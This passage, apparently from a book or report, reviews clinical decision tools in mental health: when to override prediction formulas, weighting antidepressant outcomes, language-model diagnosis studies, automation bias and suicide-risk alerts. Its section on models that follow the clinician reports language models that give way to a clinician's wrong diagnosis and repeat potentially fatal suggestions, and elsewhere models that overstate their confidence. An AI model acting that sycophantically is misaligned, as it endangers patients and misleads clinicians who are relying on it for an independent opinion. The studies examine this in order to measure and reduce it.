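Evidence from ordinary medicine is less favourable to formulas. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) found few studies that compared rules with doctors for diagnosis, and the rules were rarely better. The differences probably arose because the two used different thresholds, so some disputes about accuracy are really about how to weigh missed patients against false alarms.

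### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known example of a justified override. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor knows he has just broken his leg. The doctor is right to override the formula, because the broken leg is decisive and isn't among its inputs.

Few facts in mental health are as decisive as a broken leg, so the clinician has to weigh how much a new fact should change the prediction. Bayes' theorem provides the rule. For Anna, with the model's probabilities taken as the chances that each condition is her main problem, it becomes:

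new odds of social phobia against depression = old odds × (share of patients with social phobia for whom the fact is true / share of patients with depression for whom it is true)

PrISM gives Anna a 38% probability of social phobia and a 55% probability of depression, so the odds of social phobia against depression are 38/55, or 0.69. In the interview, she says she was afraid of speaking up at school years before her mood sank. Suppose this is true of 60% of patients whose main problem is social phobia and 20% of those whose main problem is depression. The ratio is 3, so the new odds are 0.69 × 3, or 2.07. Social phobia is now about twice as likely as depression, so the psychologist is right to override the model.

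If the figures were 24% and 20%, the ratio would be 1.2 and the new odds 0.83. The story would still be evidence of social phobia, but depression would remain more likely and the override would be a mistake. To reverse the order for Anna, the new fact has to be more than 1.45 times as common in social phobia as in depression. If PrISM had given her probabilities of 90% for depression and 9% for social phobia, the fact would have to be more than ten times as common.

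The rule also requires that the model has not already used the fact. If one of the questionnaires asked Anna about fear at school, her answer has already raised the probability of social phobia, and a psychologist who adjusts for it again counts the same evidence twice. A list of the model's inputs on the screen would help prevent this.

Psychologists rarely have exact figures like 60% and 20%, so they rely on the patients they remember. A patient whose school fears turned out to explain everything is easier to remember than several depressed patients who were merely shy as children. If psychologists judge the ratio to be 3 when it is really 1.2, the override seems as justified as it would with a broken leg.

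### Why frequent overrides lose accuracy

Suppose a tool chooses between two diagnoses and correctly diagnoses 80 of 100 patients. Each time a psychologist overrides it, she either corrects an error or replaces a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. She improves on the tool only if more than half of her overrides are right.

The tool makes only 20 errors, so at most 20 of her overrides can be good. The table shows how many patients get the right diagnosis if she overrides the tool's errors first, and how many do if she chooses cases at random.

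| Overrides | Correct diagnoses if she finds the errors first | Correct diagnoses if she chooses at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 10 | 90 | 74 |
| 20 | 100 | 68 |
| 40 | 80 | 56 |
| 60 | 60 | 44 |

A clinician who overrides the tool 40 times gains nothing even if she corrects all 20 of its errors, because her other 20 overrides replace right answers with wrong ones. Any more overrides make her less accurate than the tool. In general, someone who overrides a tool more than twice as often as it is wrong can't beat it. Beating the tool is harder with four possible diagnoses instead of two, because she can also replace one wrong answer with another.

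A more ordinary psychologist might learn something important about five patients and override the tool for each of them. If she is right about four and wrong about one, the total rises from 80 to 83. She then overrides it for another 25 patients who just don't seem depressed to her. Ten of these overrides are right and 15 are wrong, so the total falls to 78, lower than if she had stopped after the first five.

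This doesn't mean that a clinic should limit overrides. If a tool is right about only 55 of 100 patients, the psychologist has 45 errors to find, and frequent overrides may mean she has noticed them. A monthly limit would also discourage her from using important new information late in the month. It would be more useful for the clinic to ask for a short reason with each override and check later which kinds of reason tend to be right. It might find, for example, that "she was afraid at school" is a more reliable reason than "she doesn't seem depressed".

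An override can also be right and still end badly. One doctor whom Stroud and colleagues interviewed imagined a tool that flags a patient for suicide risk. The doctor talks to the patient and concludes that there is no immediate danger, but the patient later dies by suicide. The doctor worried that the alert would create legal liability. Suppose doctors speak to 200 such patients and correctly judge that each has a 1% risk of a suicide attempt. About two will still make an attempt, and those overrides will look like errors in hindsight. To judge these decisions fairly, a clinic has to consider all 200 patients and what the doctors knew at the time.

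Doctors who fear blame may follow alerts they believe are wrong, but they can still be criticised for doing so. Another psychiatrist in the interviews expected that a doctor who trusted the machine would still be at fault if the patient died.

There seem to be no published data on whether overrides in mental health care make patients better or worse off. The experiments by Jacobs and Ryan used written cases, so no patient took the drug or had the assessment. Clinic records alone would not settle the question, because they don't show how a patient would have done on the drug the doctor rejected. When the doctor and the tool recommend different drugs and both are safe, researchers could randomly assign consenting patients to one or the other. Such a trial would show whose choices work better on average, but it would have to exclude patients for whom the doctor thinks the tool's choice is dangerous.

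### Letting clinicians adjust the advice

Clinicians may reject good advice less often if they can change part of it. In later experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to predict students' test scores and offered them the forecasts of an imperfect algorithm. People were much more willing to use the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even by only a few points, so having some control seemed to matter more to them than how much they had.

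Limiting how far people can adjust a forecast also limits the error they can add, so a two-point limit allows at most two points of added error. Doctors can't make such small corrections to a diagnosis or a choice of drug, since a doctor who disagrees with a recommendation of sertraline can't prescribe something slightly different from it. But a ranking of drugs depends partly on the weight given to each outcome, which a doctor can adjust.

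Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency*, tested this with 13 psychiatrists and 9 primary care doctors, mostly from Israel, the United States and Canada. Each doctor chose an antidepressant for three invented patients, first without help and then with a prototype tool. For each of five drugs, the tool gave the probability of remission, weight gain, sexual dysfunction and fatigue. The researchers made up these probabilities using published research and expert opinion, rather than taking them from a real model.

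Every doctor used three versions of the tool, each for a different patient. One version showed only the probabilities. Another combined them into a ranking, using weights that three senior psychiatrists had agreed on for each patient. The third let the doctor set the weights with sliders and updated the ranking immediately. The researchers assigned the versions to patients at random.

| Version | Usefulness (1 to 5) | Changed their first choice | Average time |
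|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities only | 3.27 | 26.3% | 405 seconds |
| Experts' weights | 3.41 | 15.8% | 321 seconds |
| Doctor's own weights | 4.18 | 33.3% | 356 seconds |

The doctors rated the version with their own weights significantly more useful than either of the others. In an interview, one participant objected to the experts' weights, saying that weighing outcomes is "precisely the clinical work that psychiatrists should be doing." A primary care doctor preferred the experts' version because "it felt like magic" and saw little point in AI if doctors had to set the weights themselves. Only three doctors gave interviews, so these opinions may be unusual.

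The figures for changed choices are much weaker evidence. The researchers had a recorded first choice for only 56 of the 66 cases. The percentages correspond to changes in 5 of 19 cases with probabilities only, 3 of 19 with the experts' weights and 6 of 18 with the doctor's own weights. If two doctors had decided differently, the ranking could have changed, and the researchers report no statistical test of these differences.

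The doctors' accounts don't match the records either. After using their own weights, 13 of 22 said they had changed their first choice. The records show only 6 changes and are missing the first choice for 4 doctors, so at least 3 of the 13 reported a change that the records contradict. Some doctors here apparently overstated the tool's influence, whereas those in Ryan's experiment understated it. Perhaps they meant that the tool had affected their thinking but not their choice of drug.

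Kleinerman and colleagues conclude that adjustable weights can support more informed decisions. But the study had no correct answers to check decisions against, so nobody can tell whether the six changes were improvements. If they were mistakes, a tool that changes more decisions would be worse. Doctors who rejected the experts' ranking may likewise have been protecting their patients from poor advice or ignoring good advice.

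Sliders also make it easy for a doctor to arrive at the answer they wanted. One participant said the tool had confirmed the decision they already had in mind. That could be a useful check, but it could also mean the doctor moved the sliders until the ranking matched that decision.

### How weights change the best drug

One of the invented patients, Emma, shows how much the weights matter. She is a middle-aged professional with moderate to severe depression who worries about sexual dysfunction and weight gain. She has passive thoughts of suicide but no plan. These are the tool's estimates for her, leaving out fatigue to keep the calculation short:

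| Drug | Remission | Weight gain | Sexual dysfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escitalopram | 42% | 3% | 17% |
| Sertraline | 46% | 5% | 25% |
| Bupropion | 39% | 1.2% | 5% |
| Venlafaxine | 44% | 6.5% | 10% |
| Mirtazapine | 41% | 50% | 3% |

The tool calculates a weighted average for each drug. A side effect counts as 1 minus its risk, so that a higher score is always better:

score = (a × remission + b × (1 − weight gain) + c × (1 − sexual dysfunction)) / (a + b + c)

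The weights are a, b and c. The prototype first put the predictions on a common scale, but this example uses the unscaled probabilities, so its scores and rankings may differ from those the doctors saw. With equal weights, bupropion's score is (0.39 + 0.988 + 0.95) / 3, or 0.776. With weights of 4, 1 and 1, it is (4 × 0.39 + 0.988 + 0.95) / 6, or 0.583.

| Drug | Remission only | Equal weights | Weights of 4, 1 and 1 |
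|---|---|---|---|
| Escitalopram | 0.420 | 0.740 | 0.580 |
| Sertraline | **0.460** | 0.720 | 0.590 |
| Bupropion | 0.390 | **0.776** | 0.583 |
| Venlafaxine | 0.440 | 0.758 | **0.599** |
| Mirtazapine | 0.410 | 0.627 | 0.518 |

Sertraline ranks first if only remission matters. If remission and the two side effects have equal weight, bupropion ranks first because it has few side effects, although it has the lowest chance of remission. With each side effect's weight held at 1, bupropion stays first until the weight for remission reaches about 2.1. Venlafaxine then ranks first up to about 6.8, and sertraline after that.

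A person could make any of the three choices while reading the probabilities correctly. If Emma mainly wants to recover as quickly as possible, she has a reason to choose sertraline. If sexual dysfunction would make her stop treatment or damage her relationship, bupropion may be better for her. A doctor who had already settled on either drug could make it rank first by moving one slider, so it would be safer to agree the weights with Emma before looking at the ranking.

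Now suppose the weights stay at 4, 1 and 1, but the estimate of remission on venlafaxine is 5 points too high. At 39% instead of 44%, its score falls from 0.599 to 0.566, and it drops from first to fourth, behind sertraline, bupropion and escitalopram. Even an error of 2 points would put sertraline ahead. Models that predict response to antidepressants are not precise enough to rule out an error of that size. The software could recalculate the ranking repeatedly with slightly different estimates and show venlafaxine and sertraline as a tie if their order kept changing.

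Kleinerman and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of the weighted average. It assumes that a better result on one outcome can always make up for a worse result on another. Emma may feel that a 50% risk of weight gain rules out mirtazapine, however well the drug works. A doctor can respect that by removing mirtazapine from the list, but no slider setting represents this preference exactly.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

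If Emma's doctor thinks venlafaxine has a 39% chance of working and the tool's estimate is 44%, the difference is factual, and better data could show which figure is closer. The broken-leg rule applies if the doctor has a good reason for the lower figure, such as a previous drug trial that the tool didn't take into account. Without such a reason, changing the estimate tends to make it less accurate.

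A doctor who accepts all the estimates but chooses bupropion over the top-ranked drug, because Emma cares most about avoiding side effects, isn't undertrusting the software. Data from another 100,000 patients might show that the risk of sexual dysfunction on sertraline is 22% instead of 25%, but wouldn't show how much Emma minds it. The weight given to each outcome should come from Emma as far as possible, as the side-effect weights in PETRUSHKA come from patients. Neither the software's developers nor a panel of senior psychiatrists can know her weights in advance, and her doctor may also guess wrongly.

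The two kinds of disagreement can be hard to tell apart. A doctor who distrusts the remission estimates may lower the weight for remission until bupropion ranks first. The software would then wrongly record that Emma had expressed a preference for fewer side effects, and the developers would not learn that a doctor doubted their estimates.

A tool could ask a doctor who rejects its first choice whether an estimate seems wrong or the patient has different priorities. If 30 of 40 doctors who rejected venlafaxine gave their patients' priorities as the reason, the developers should reconsider the default weights. If 30 doubted the tool's estimate of the drug's chance of working, the developers should check that estimate against how patients who took the drug fared.

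## Advice from language models

A ranking tool like the one for Emma keeps estimates and weights separate, so a doctor can see which of them she disagrees with. Large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, mix the two in prose. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and the models write their answers piece by piece. If the answer is "sertraline would be a sensible first choice", the doctor has no remission rate or weight to question.

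A language model answering in free text can name any diagnosis, or suggest a blood test in case a thyroid disorder explains Anna's low mood, while PrISM must divide a total probability of 100% among four treatments. The language model can also use facts that no questionnaire covers, such as chemotherapy. But without a fixed list of outcomes, its answers don't provide four probabilities to compare, and two differently worded answers may give the same advice.

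The wording of a question can also change the answer. *Prompts Without Evidence*, a 2026 study of models that process text and images, compared people with major depression and a control group. It found that a change in the input raised the average probability of depression that the models assigned in both groups, and it attributed such shifts to mentions of brain scans. A cue that raises the probability in both groups doesn't help a clinician tell who is depressed.

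The quality of a language model's prose does not show how reliable its answer is. *Patterns vs. Patients* (Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on Polish life stories. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, explained its diagnoses in bad grammar with nonexistent words, yet tied for third on accuracy. Other models wrote long, confident explanations for wrong diagnoses.

### Three ways to estimate uncertainty

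The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) did this with 45 invented cases that varied in the strength and consistency of the evidence. The model chose the right diagnosis in 93.5% of trials and gave an average confidence of 78.4%, so it was underconfident overall. Its confidence still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, since a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 88% of the time.

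But the errors clustered in one group of cases with moderately strong, conflicting evidence, where the model's confidence was too high. Anna's case is similar, since she has signs of two conditions. Newer or more capable GPT models weren't necessarily better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a clinic would need to repeat the test for each version it uses.

Another method is to ask the same question several times. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so their answers vary. The software groups answers that mean the same thing and measures how much the answers vary in meaning. One such measure, semantic entropy, applies the entropy formula to the groups.

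The software can also split an answer into separate claims and look for each one in the patient's record or a treatment guideline. This can catch hallucinations, false statements the model has made up. Suppose a model recommends sertraline for Anna because she has been low for most of a year, has never had a manic episode, and could take the drug for both depression and social anxiety. Her record confirms the low mood, and a guideline could confirm that sertraline is used for both conditions. If the record doesn't mention mania, the claim that she has never had a manic episode has no support. Perhaps nobody asked her, and the answer matters because antidepressants can trigger mania in people with bipolar disorder.

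In *AI and the Future of Psychiatry*, the psychiatrist Christoph Correll (2026) describes a decision support system that his group is developing. The system may not make a recommendation when important information is missing. Instead, it generates questions, for example about liver problems or past mania.

True claims can still lead to a wrong conclusion, so checking the claims is not enough. The record of the man on chemotherapy would confirm all his symptoms, but not that depression explains them.

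### Ten answers about Anna

Suppose the psychologist gives a language model a summary of Anna's questionnaires and asks ten times for the most likely main diagnosis. The ten answers are all worded differently, but they fall into three groups.

| Meaning | Examples of the answers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | "Major depressive disorder", "a depressive episode", "clinical depression" | 6 |
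| Social anxiety | "Social anxiety disorder", "social phobia with secondary low mood" | 3 |
| Bipolar disorder | "Bipolar II disorder, currently depressed" | 1 |

If the software compared only the wording, it would count ten different answers and report an entropy of 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. Grouped by meaning, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is:

−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.90

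The result depends on how the software groups the answers. If it grouped "bipolar II disorder, currently depressed" with the depression answers, it would report seven against three and an entropy of 0.61, and would hide the one answer that could change the choice of drug. Ten samples also give only a rough estimate. If six of ten answers are depression, the model's long-run share of depression answers could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 80%.

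Even a precise share would measure only how often the model gives an answer, not how often that answer is right. Suppose Anna's main problem is social anxiety, but the summary leaves out her fear of speaking up at school, and the model answers "depression" 98% of the time for summaries like hers. All ten answers will be "depression" in about 82% of such cases (0.98 to the power of 10), so the entropy will be zero even though the diagnosis is wrong. The ten answers come from the same model and the same summary, so a gap in either can affect them all.

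Drożdż and colleagues had 16 models assess each life story three times. Three of the stories came from patients with narcissistic personality disorder, and 14 of the models did not give the right diagnosis in any of their nine attempts at these stories. Gemini 3 Pro correctly diagnosed one of the three patients in all three attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly diagnosed one patient in two of three attempts. A few more attempts would probably not have produced the right diagnosis from the other 14 models.

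### Tests on psychiatric diagnosis

The life stories in that study came from 50- to 70-minute interviews with three patients with borderline personality disorder, three with narcissistic personality disorder and one healthy volunteer. Four clinicians had confirmed each patient's diagnosis. The comparison group was three psychiatrists and three psychotherapists who read the same transcripts and had never met the patients.

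The professionals gave the right diagnosis 51.4% of the time. Twelve of the 16 models scored 57.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 71.4%. But there were only seven stories, so each one accounts for 14 percentage points. A model that always recognises the borderline patients and the healthy person but always misses the narcissistic patients scores exactly 57.1%, and most models did something close to this. The professionals also agreed with each other only slightly (kappa 0.11), and they lacked the information they would normally get from meeting a patient.

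The professionals and the models rated their confidence from 1 ("guessing") to 4 ("completely confident"). The models averaged 2.94 and the professionals 2.52. The professionals chose "guessing" for 19% of their diagnoses. The models never chose it, so a psychologist using one of them would not have seen any diagnosis marked as a guess. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average confidence, 3.69, although it was wrong in 6 of 21 attempts. The four levels are too broad to show calibration in the strict sense.

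Drożdż and colleagues suggest that the models avoid the word "narcissistic" because developers train them to be agreeable, and the label may sound insulting to the person telling the story. The models rated the severity of the same three patients' problems more accurately than the professionals did, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Researchers could test it by rewriting the stories in the third person.

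*MentalBench* (2026) is much larger, with 24,750 invented cases covering 23 disorders. The researchers, working with a psychiatrist, turned the DSM-5 criteria into rules, and three language models wrote cases that followed them. Each case came with four possible diagnoses. In some cases, two diagnoses fit the symptoms equally well, and the right answer was to choose both. In others, a further detail ruled one out. The table gives the share of cases that four of the 22 models got exactly right.

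| Model | Complete clinical summary | Patient's own fragmentary account | Two diagnoses fit | A detail rules one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94% | 90% | 22% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 91% | 15% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 88% | 35% | 60% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 85% | 84% | 54% | 29% |

The first three models, all commercial, usually gave only one diagnosis when two fitted. Qwen, which its developer publishes for others to run, gave both more often, but it also did so when a detail ruled one out. Anna's answers fit two conditions, so the commercial models would often have named only one. The paper calls this a failure to calibrate, using the term for how many diagnoses a model gives rather than how accurate its stated probabilities are.

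The models did much better on the last type of case when the instructions told them to choose only one diagnosis. Apparently they could pick the right diagnosis but couldn't work out how many to pick. A psychologist can't give that instruction for Anna without already knowing whether she has one condition or two.

A model that named only one of two fitting diagnoses got no credit, although its answer might still have been useful. The cases also follow the manual more neatly than real patients do. All four models now have successors, so these percentages describe 2025 models, not current ones.

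Neither study tested treatment choice or suicide risk. Correll reports that in work with the Mayo Clinic on 40,000 patients, outcomes were better when clinicians had happened to choose the treatment his group's system would now suggest. He doesn't say how much better. Doctors may depart from standard treatment more often when a patient is harder to treat, which would produce the same pattern even if the system's suggestions were no better than the treatments doctors chose instead.

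### Experiments with clinicians

Early trials tested whether access to a language model makes doctors more accurate. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) studied doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), GPT-4 did well alone, but doctors with access to it did not reason significantly better than doctors with conventional resources. In a later trial on decisions about patient care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer.

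Everett, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested a more structured arrangement with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each assessed a case independently, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians did better this way than with conventional resources, whether the AI's opinion came first or second, but the combination did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

These trials used whatever advice the model produced. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) deliberately inserted errors into the advice. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan with 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. For half of the doctors, chosen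 at random, three of the six recommendations contained errors. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the reasoning score in those cases fell by about 28 points. Training did not prevent this, but all the doctors in the trial were trained, so the trial can't show whether training reduced the harm.

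The trial also had no group without advice, so some of the gap may come from help that the second group missed rather than from harm caused by the errors.

A 2026 follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy with 72 AI-trained doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. This time all the doctors received advice containing errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. For each case, this half also saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light that combined the ratings of three other language models. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than the other doctors' scores, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

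The traffic light works like an ensemble whose members come from different developers. It has a good chance of catching an error a researcher has inserted, because nothing would lead the other models to make it too. Errors that models make on their own may be harder to catch. If a traffic light for the narcissistic patients had relied on three of the 14 models that always missed them, it might well have been green.

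General warnings seem less useful than warnings about a particular case. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 500 members of the public. Structured information about the risks of language models reduced participants' trust but did not make them more confident about deciding when to rely on the models.

The doctors in Goh's study did not work in mental health, and the published summaries of the other trials don't mention psychiatric cases. Wrong advice probably pulls mental health clinicians towards wrong answers too, since Jacobs and colleagues found this effect in decisions about antidepressants, but the size of the effect may differ. A psychologist who doubts a diagnosis of depression has no test like the X-ray a doctor can order to check for pneumonia. She can only ask the patient more questions, though participants in studies with written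 cases can't do this.

### Models that follow the clinician

PrISM gives the same result whatever the psychologist believes. When she asks a language model, she may reveal her opinion in the question, for example by writing "I think this is depression. Do you agree?" The answer may then repeat her view while appearing to be a second opinion.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how a clinician's input affects language models' recommendations. They used 61 case records from the New England Journal of Medicine, which are not specifically psychiatric. They tested eight models in 21 configurations, first with the case alone and then with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps. Even when they included the list, they instructed the models to make their own analysis.

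When an expert's list included the right diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of this gain came from copying. When the list left out the right diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the misguided next steps that clinicians had judged potentially fatal.

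In another test, a simulated clinician argued against the model's diagnosis. The table shows how often three configurations gave way.

| Model | Switched when the clinician was right | Switched when the clinician was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 26% | 6% |

Suppose a psychologist and a model disagree about a diagnosis, exactly one of them is right, and each is equally likely to be. If she argues her case and GPT-4o switches to her diagnosis, the chance that she is right rises only from 50% to 51%, because the model switches almost as often when she is wrong. With GPT-5 and extended reasoning, the chance rises to about 81%, but that model rarely switches, even when she is right.

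The psychologist can get the model's answer before she reveals her own, as Lopez and colleagues recommend for models that are easily swayed by the user's view. She can still record her own judgement first, provided she doesn't paste it into the prompt. If she has to share her view, she can add that she isn't confident in it. In tests with three models, such statements largely restored the accuracy lost to misleading lists and kept the benefit of good ones, but they did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions.

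Lopez and colleagues reduced potentially fatal suggestions by running each case 20 times and keeping only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Across all models, the share of potentially fatal suggestions that got through fell from 32.1% to 5.3%, while 73.1% of the helpful steps remained. Repeated sampling can remove errors that a model makes occasionally, but not those it makes every time.

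### Reliance without a correct answer

If Anna's doctor asks a language model whether to start with sertraline or bupropion, no record can confirm the answer. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) propose judging such a recommendation by how far it holds when the question changes. They call this its warrant and estimate it with four tests.

Suppose the doctor asks which of the two drugs to try first for an adult with moderate depression and social anxiety, and the model recommends sertraline. The results below are invented.

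| Test | Change to the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | None, asked ten more times | Sertraline every time |
| Rewording | Drugs in reverse order, or "which is the worse choice?" | Sertraline still preferred |
| Narrower cases | The patient has had seizures, or would stop treatment over sexual side effects | Bupropion for the patient worried about sexual side effects |
| Wider or related cases | Any adult with depression, or a teenager with both conditions | Sertraline still preferred |

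A recommendation that changes under repetition or rewording has no warrant. One that changes only in narrower cases has conditional warrant, and one that passes those but changes in wider cases has basic warrant. Strong warrant requires passing all four tests. The sertraline recommendation has conditional warrant here. From the reversal, the doctor can see that she should ask Anna how she feels about sexual side effects before relying on the advice, which she could not have learned from a stated confidence of 80%.

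A lack of warrant doesn't necessarily mean the model is poor. Venlafaxine and sertraline were almost tied for Emma, so a model that alternated between them would correctly indicate that neither was clearly better.

Vardi and Sedoc tried the tests on 100 everyday questions with seven models. They had no correct answers to compare against, so they checked whether people agreed more on questions where the recommendation had stronger warrant. People clearly did for six of the models. For five, warrant and stated confidence together explained significantly more of the differences in agreement than stated confidence alone. Two models expressed 100% confidence in a recommendation that they reversed when asked again. On another 40 questions, for which experts had reviewed or set the category in advance, the tests gave the same category for 30% to 60% of the questions, depending on the model.

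This is modest support for using the tests in a clinic, because agreement among members of the public about everyday choices is weak evidence of what is right for a patient. The tests also require about 30 extra queries per recommendation. Someone who knows psychiatry should choose the narrower cases, since a list that omits seizures or past mania could miss the most important reversal.

The tests also can't detect a mistake that a model makes consistently. Suppose a doctor asks one of the 14 models whether a patient has borderline or narcissistic personality disorder. If the model avoids the narcissistic label however she phrases the question, its answer could pass all four tests and receive strong warrant while being wrong.

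### Authorised products

Very few language models are authorised to support decisions about individual patients. According to Verhees and colleagues, only one such system, Prof. Valmed, counted as a medical device in the European Union in January 2026. They knew of no medical device for mental health that used a large language model.

That count may already be out of date. In October 2026 Correll said that his group's psychiatric system was "cleared to sell", but he named neither the product nor the regulator. In the United States, software that meets the four conditions for exemption can be sold without authorisation as a device, so a regulator may not have reviewed the system's accuracy. Correll's group also wants to claim that the system is better than usual care, but he acknowledges that they must first show that it doesn't hallucinate.

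## Alerts for suicide risk and mental health crises

Health services have used suicide risk models for longer than language models. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has run one every month since 2017, so researchers can study what happened to its patients rather than relying on written cases. To interpret their results, it helps to know how much a prediction can achieve when the outcome is rare.

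### Why most alerts are false alarms

Suppose that 500 of 100,000 patients will attempt suicide in the coming year, and that a model has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Will attempt suicide | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 250 | 4,975 | 5,225 |
| Not flagged | 250 | 94,525 | 94,775 |

Of the 5,225 people the model flags, 250 will attempt suicide, a positive predictive value of 4.8%. The model wrongly flags only one in twenty of the people who will not attempt suicide, but they outnumber those who will by 199 to 1. If attempts were one-tenth as common, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 0.5%.

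A calibrated risk of 5% can still be useful, because it is about ten times the average in this group. Whether it justifies a response depends on how much time the response takes and how much harm it could do. A doctor who talks for ten minutes with each of 20 such patients spends 3 hours and 20 minutes to reach one who would otherwise attempt suicide. If these conversations and the support that followed prevented one attempt in five, 5,225 conversations would take 871 hours and prevent about 50 attempts. The one-in-five figure is a guess, and *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* describes the benefit of acting on such alerts as uncertain. The same 5% would be a very poor reason to keep someone in hospital against their will, since 19 of every 20 people detained would not have attempted suicide.

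Patients without a flag have an average risk of only 0.26%, but there are so many of them that they account for half of all attempts. Some are just below the threshold, and others may have had a crisis that isn't in their records. The data in the workload study, for example, did not include relevant life events, so a patient whose partner left yesterday could have the same score as last week. A "low risk" label is therefore not a reason to skip asking about suicide.

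### Whether an alert changes what clinicians do

An alert can't help a patient if the clinician ignores it. The Vanderbilt trial tested how much clinicians' responses depend on the form of the alert. It took place in neurology clinics like the one Anna visits for her headaches.

The hospital had already tested the model without showing clinicians its results. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, report that it performed well outside psychiatry among 77,973 patients. But its performance varied between settings, and they advise recalibrating the model before using it in a new one.

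In the trial, the software randomly assigned one of two alerts to each visit by a patient with a predicted risk of at least 2%. The interruptive alert opened a window that the clinician could act on or dismiss. The passive alert only added the words "elevated suicide risk score" to the patient summary panel, and the clinician had to move the cursor over the alert to open the same window.

| | Interruptive alert | Passive alert |
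|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Notes contain an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

With the interruptive alert, the share of visits in which clinicians chose to assess was about 11 times higher, a very large difference. Walsh and colleagues describe the rate as 18 times higher, but that figure is an odds ratio (121/168 against 12/295).

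A decision to assess doesn't prove that an assessment took place. In the interruptive group, the notes contain no assessment after 58 of the 121 decisions to assess. Some clinicians may have asked about suicide without writing it down, and others may have chosen to assess just to close the window.

A year earlier, without any alerts, clinicians in the same clinics had documented an assessment in 8% of visits by patients with similar predicted risks, compared with 4% with the passive alert. Clinicians may have come to expect an interruption whenever a patient was at risk, which would be a form of automation bias. This comparison was not randomised, so other differences between the two years could also explain the drop.

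The trial measured clinicians' decisions, not whether patients were better off. Every patient above the threshold had one of the two alerts, so the trial can't show what would have happened without alerts. The records show no suicide attempts, suicidal thoughts or psychiatric admissions in the 30 days after these visits. If the average predicted risk of 3.3% were correct and the interruptive alert prevented a quarter of attempts, a trial would need about 6,500 visits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that benefit. That would take 11 years at the Vanderbilt trial's pace.

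Walsh and colleagues call for a larger trial against usual care. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes a comparison with usual care among mental health patients in three large health systems. In a stepped-wedge trial, clinics switch to the new method one after another in random order, so each clinic provides data from before and after the switch.

### What clinicians thought of crisis predictions

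Four community mental health teams in Birmingham, England, received lists of patients instead of alerts during visits. Each week, Garriga and colleagues' model estimates the risk that people who have had at least two crises will have another within 28 days.

Crises are common in this group, so alerts for a crisis are right more often than alerts for suicide. Of 1,000 weekly predictions, about 40 precede a crisis. With a sensitivity of 58% and a specificity of 85%, the model would flag 23 of those 40 and raise 144 false alarms, so 14% of its alerts would be correct (its positive predictive value).

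From November 2018 to May 2019, each team received a list every two weeks of the 25 patients with the highest predicted risk. The 60 clinicians, mostly nurses, disagreed with only 7% of the predictions they reviewed. But in about two thirds of 935 reviews, the team was already managing the risk, and in another 15% somebody had contacted the patient within the past week. The teams planned a new phone call or visit in 114 cases (12%).

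A week later, the clinicians recorded whether each prediction had helped. The paper reports that 64% of predictions were useful, but that figure is the share of ticks that marked a benefit (602 of 942), and clinicians could tick several benefits on one form. They ticked "not useful" on 340 of the 856 forms. By that count, predictions were useful in about 60% of cases. One of the four teams ticked "not useful" on 145 of its 202 forms (72%), while the other three did so on between 27% and 33% of theirs. Garriga and colleagues could not explain the difference.

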